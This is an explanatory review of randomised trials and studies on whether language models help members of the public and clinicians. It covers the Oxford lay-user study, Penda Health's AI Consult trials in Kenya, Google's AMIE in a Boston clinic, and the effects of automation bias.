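The tests of harmful advice gave each model a complete written case, and no patient acted on the replies. In ordinary use, patients decide what to tell the model and how to interpret its answer. Doctors may follow its advice, change it or never read it. Trials with real users measure how much of a model's ability remains useful when people make these choices.

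### The same models, alone and with users

Bean, Payne and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, ran a randomised study with 1,298 adults in the UK. They reported it in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2025), and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right action for each. In one, the participant plays a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered. Four other doctors supplied the lists of relevant conditions, which for the headache include meningitis and a bleed around the brain. Naming one condition from the list was enough for a correct answer.

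The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
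| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group did better than the model users at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of success. If about a third of the model users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what action to take. Across all groups, about 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

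### Where the information got lost

The first three rows of the table show two separate drops in how often a relevant condition was named. On average, the models named one 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only 69% of the time in conversation. Users then named one in their final answers about half as often as the models had in conversation.

To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answers could be. The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the case. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but one was told to lie down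 in a dark room, while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

Users also had trouble judging the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Someone choosing at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so the users' judgement added little. Their shorter lists also gave them fewer chances to include a correct condition, which explains part of the drop.

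A doctor would have dealt with the first loss by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's first account and a usable case description the "preformulation gap". Exam questions don't test this step because they already provide the usable description. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of them.

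The participants were paid £2.25 to act as patients, and had to describe symptoms they had read about rather than felt. Real patients know more about their own symptoms and have a stronger reason to get the answer right, but they may also be frightened or in pain. We can't tell from the study which of these differences matters more, and it didn't measure anyone's health.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

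Bean and colleagues tested whether MedQA would have predicted the result. They selected 236 MedQA questions involving the conditions in the ten scenarios and gave them to the three models with five solved examples. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's MedQA score was higher than the share of its users who named a relevant condition. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users named a relevant condition. The two sets of scores were also largely uncorrelated, so a model's score on a scenario's exam questions was a poor guide to how well its users did in that scenario.

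The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the gap. There were 236 MedQA questions for ten scenarios, so each scenario's score is based on about 24 questions, and a score of 80% has a margin of error of 16 points either way. That much noise could hide a moderate correlation. The study also compared only three models, so it can't show whether models with higher MedQA scores generally help their users more. The studies that correlate exam scores with performance on clinical tasks are better suited to ranking models, but they don't include users.

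Simulated patients are a cheaper substitute for people. The researchers had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, well above the human results. They also behaved much more uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right action or none did.

If one scenario's simulated score for choosing an action was 10 points higher than another's, its human score was only 2 to 3 points higher on average. For naming conditions, the simulated and human scores were unrelated. Presumably a simulated patient writes clear messages and reads the whole reply, so it doesn't lose information the way people do.

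### Would newer models do better?

These models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues accept that newer ones would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better.

GPT-4o already named conditions successfully 94.7% of the time when it had the whole scenario, so more medical knowledge could hardly help with that task. Any improvement would have to come from the conversation, for example from a model that asks about missing symptoms or makes one recommendation stand out. Current models may well be better at this. Better medical judgement could help more with choosing an action, where GPT-4o alone was right only 64.7% of the time.

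No replication with newer models and real users seems to have been published. A Chinese trial comes closest. According to its registry record, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, it enrolled 6,360 people and ended in July 2025. Veeva's *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* describes a design in which participants make a first guess and then use either DeepSeek or a search engine. The trial's results do not seem to be out yet.

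Google Research's *SymptomAI* describes an even larger randomised study, in which 13,917 participants each talked to one of five AI agents about their symptoms. The study can show which way of interviewing works best, but not whether any of the agents is better than a search engine, because it only compares them with each other. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* tested models from 2026, but with scripted and simulated patients, which the Oxford results give us reason to distrust.

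A small trial in South Korea suggests that chatbots are more helpful when users don't have to supply all the information. Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs in Patients*, gave dialysis patients one of two GPT-4o chatbots or standard care for four weeks. Both chatbots drew on the same medical material, but the personalised one also had the patient's own clinical data. Its users reported less need for information about diet and medication than users of the general chatbot (2.93 compared with 3.86 on a five-point scale). But the personalised chatbot did not significantly beat standard care. With only 14 patients per group, the trial could detect only very large effects, and it did not show whether the patients were healthier.

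### Doctors with a model at hand

Doctors should be better than the public at describing a case and judging the reply. Yet in a well-known trial from 2024, Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 hardly improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did very well alone. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists the results of this trial and two later ones:

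| Trial | Doctors | Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 50 | Diagnostic reasoning, six cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | 92 | Treatment decisions, five cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | 20 | List of ten possible diagnoses, 302 cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The first two trials used GPT-4, and the third used a fine-tuned version of Google's PaLM 2. In the 2024 trial, doctors with access to the model closed 2 points, or 11%, of the 18-point gap between doctors without access and the model alone. In the other two trials, they closed 91% and 50% of the gap.

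The later trials tested different tasks, so their better results don't show that doctors had learned to use the models. The type of answer may explain part of the improvement. A doctor who has settled on one diagnosis must give it up to benefit from a better one, but a doctor writing a treatment plan or a list of ten diagnoses can add the model's suggestions to their own.

All three trials scored reasoning on tidy written cases, and none followed patients. Because someone else had already collected the facts, the trials also provide little evidence about whether a busy doctor would give the model the information it needs.

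### Changing the workflow in Kenya

Penda Health runs a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice. In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, a tool that used a language model to comment on the clinician's notes. Clinicians had to click a button to get the comments. They did so in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct feedback.

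*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda changed the tool in January 2025. The new version runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes a field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medication. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one means the clinician may want to look at a comment. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must read before continuing, though the decision remains theirs.

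Penda needed several attempts to settle when AI Consult should check the clinician's notes. It first considered checking them when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The team also had to raise the threshold for red alerts about missing medical history, because clinicians ignore alerts when there are too many. AI Consult uses GPT-4o with a long prompt that includes Kenyan guidelines and solved examples, and has no medical fine-tuning. Penda preferred a fast model to a slower reasoning model because even good advice is of little use once the clinician has made a decision.

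The 2025 study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, some with the tool and some without, and independent physicians rated the notes for errors. With the tool, diagnostic errors were 16% less common and treatment errors were 13% less common. The effect grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool.

Korom and colleagues also report that one diagnostic error disappeared for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. We can work out from this how common errors were without the tool:

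$$\text{error rate without the tool} = \frac{1/\text{visits per error avoided}}{\text{relative reduction}}.$$

For diagnosis this is $(1/18.1)/0.16$, or about 35% of visits, and for treatment $(1/13.9)/0.13$, or about 55%. Yet on follow-up calls, only 4.3% of patients treated without the tool and 3.8% of those treated with it said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the errors therefore did no harm, or none that the patients had noticed by the time of the call.

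The physicians judged the clinicians' notes, so a tool that prompts fuller notes could lower the error count without changing the care. Errors in history-taking fell the most, by 32%, which fits this explanation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also rated the visits, and its ratings showed a larger fall in treatment errors than the physicians' did (22% compared with 13%). The difference matters because OpenAI also made the tool's model, and several of the study's authors work for OpenAI or Penda.

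### The randomised trial

A mostly new team, including three Penda researchers from the 2025 study, then tested nearly the same tool in one of the most informative trials so far. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned AI Consult to 52 of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The trial ran from April to July 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients.

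The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. The raw failure rate was therefore slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment is reasonable because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw clinicians with the tool and 401 saw clinicians without it, while at another the numbers were 310 and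 723. Still, a benefit that appears only after adjustment is weak evidence that the tool helps.

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. Reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events, which included six deaths, to the tool. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths.

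The trial's two-week follow-up was also short. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) about a child whose illness AI Consult had helped find. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment, and the child may need surgery. Without the tool, Njeri said, "That child would have just gone home." That would have counted as a failure in the trial only if the illness had come to light within 14 days.

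Expert reviewers rated the notes from 2,000 visits and found those written with AI Consult clearly better, with about 1.7 times the odds of an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan. But when the researchers looked at particular decisions, they found no significant improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition. Some of these groups were small, but the pattern still supports the suspicion that the tool improved the notes more than the care.

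The model cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient. This might make the system worthwhile even if the health benefit is small, although the 4 cents doesn't include the cost of building and running it.

The Gates Foundation paid for the trial but had no role in its design or analysis. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help, and two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and good digital records, so the tool might help more in clinics with weaker care, or less in ones that couldn't support it.

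The method in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) could help distinguish better care from better-written notes. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Clinic physicians examined and treated the same patients, then judged the plans without knowing which version was written with the model's help. Laboratory tests provided a further check that doesn't depend on the quality of the writing.

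### Google's AMIE in a Boston clinic

AMIE is a Google system that interviews patients by text chat. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists a trial of an earlier version in which actors played the patients. AMIE's first three suggestions included the right diagnosis in 90% of cases, compared with 76% for primary care doctors.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston primary care clinic. Each patient had booked an urgent appointment and described their problem to AMIE up to five days before it. Their doctor then received the conversation and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

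AMIE's design addresses the first loss in the Oxford study. It keeps a running summary of the case, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, and uses these to choose its next question. Before giving an assessment, it summarises the case for the patient, who can correct any errors. The version in this study ran on Google's general Gemini 2.5 models without medical fine-tuning, so its interviewing skill came from prompts and the software around the model.

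Two patients missed their appointments, which left 98 for analysis. Eight weeks later, three doctors used the records to decide each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis first in 56% of cases, among the first three in 75% and somewhere in its list in 90%. Raters who didn't know whether a plan came from AMIE or a doctor found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness. They rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money.

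This comparison isn't independent, because the doctors could read AMIE's diagnoses before making their own. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it may just have been what a doctor concluded after seeing AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these patients than for those with a confirming test. Their problems may have been simpler, or AMIE may have influenced the diagnosis it was later scored against.

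A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. But a system that needed stopping in 3% of conversations would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 without a stop. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health problems. The supervising physicians added or corrected something in three cases. In one, AMIE treated a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports up to six such cases in the published version and notes that Google's parent company funded the study.

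*The Lancet* published that version in October 2026. Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), emphasizes the relationship between patients and doctors. In interviews, doctors said they could spend more of the visit on advice and that patients arrived better prepared. But every patient used AMIE, so the study can't show that these visits went better than ordinary ones. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger study that could make that comparison.

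### When good advice helps and bad advice spreads

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output without checking it enough. It can make a clinician follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the computer didn't mention it. The opposite fault is to ignore good advice. A clinician's accuracy with a model depends on both:

$$A = a + (1-a)\,r f - a\,w g.$$

Here $a$ is the clinician's accuracy alone, $r$ is the share of the clinician's errors on which the model is right, and $f$ is how often the clinician then accepts the correction. In the last term, $w$ is the share of the clinician's correct decisions on which the model is wrong, and $g$ is how often the clinician then gives up the correct decision. These invented examples all start from a clinician who is right 75% of the time:

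| Clinician and model | $r$ | $w$ | $f$ | $g$ | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical clinician, good model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 78% |
| Trusting clinician, good model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 85% |
| Discerning clinician, good model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Trusting clinician, weak model | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 65% |

A clinician who trusts a good model can be more accurate than a sceptical one, even though automation bias causes some errors they would otherwise have avoided. If the model is weak, the same trust makes the clinician less accurate than they would be alone. Average accuracy also doesn't measure how serious the errors are, so even with a good model, the trusting clinician could do more harm than the sceptical one if the model's few mistakes are dangerous.

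In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42, and were neutral about the other 40. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases.

In at least 439 of those 716 cases, clinicians failed to follow good advice fully and the experts thought they had no good reason. This minimum assumes that the 716 include all 82 alerts with neutral or bad advice and all 195 with full compliance. Bad advice can account for at most 82 of the unjustified responses, so at these clinics, failing to follow good advice fully was a much more common problem than following bad advice. Workload or a lack of tests and drugs may explain some of these failures.

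But the experts reviewed only red alerts. Automation bias could also arise when AI Consult shows a green mark next to a mistake and the clinician takes it as approval, and the trial doesn't show how often this happened. Clinicians with the tool classified 50% of eligible patients as at risk of diabetes, compared with 54% for clinicians without it. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had helped to identify people who already had diabetes and so didn't belong in the at-risk group. The difference could also be due to false reassurance from green marks, or to chance, since the researchers tested many outcomes.

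Better models should make such mistakes rarer, but clinicians may then check less often. Agweyu and colleagues also warn that long reliance on a tool could erode clinicians' skills, which would lower $a$, the accuracy they fall back on when the model is wrong. A 12-week trial is too short to detect this. In Boston, the supervising physicians worried that doctors might fixate on AMIE's first suggestions. In 57% of the 44 surveys from doctors who had been able to read AMIE's conversation, the doctor said it had probably or definitely changed what they did in the appointment. The survey doesn't show whether the changes were for the better.

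Across these studies, users benefited most reliably from a model's ability when they had little extra work to do. AI Consult checks notes that the clinician has to write anyway and gives feedback before the plan is final, and AMIE prompts the user for the information it needs. In the Oxford study, members of the public had to work out which symptoms mattered and then which suggestion to believe, and they lost most of the benefit of the models' ability. But users who do less work also have fewer chances to notice that the model is wrong. A clinician who has examined the patient and written down a diagnosis before seeing the model's advice can at least compare the two, which a patient who consults a chatbot alone usually can't do.
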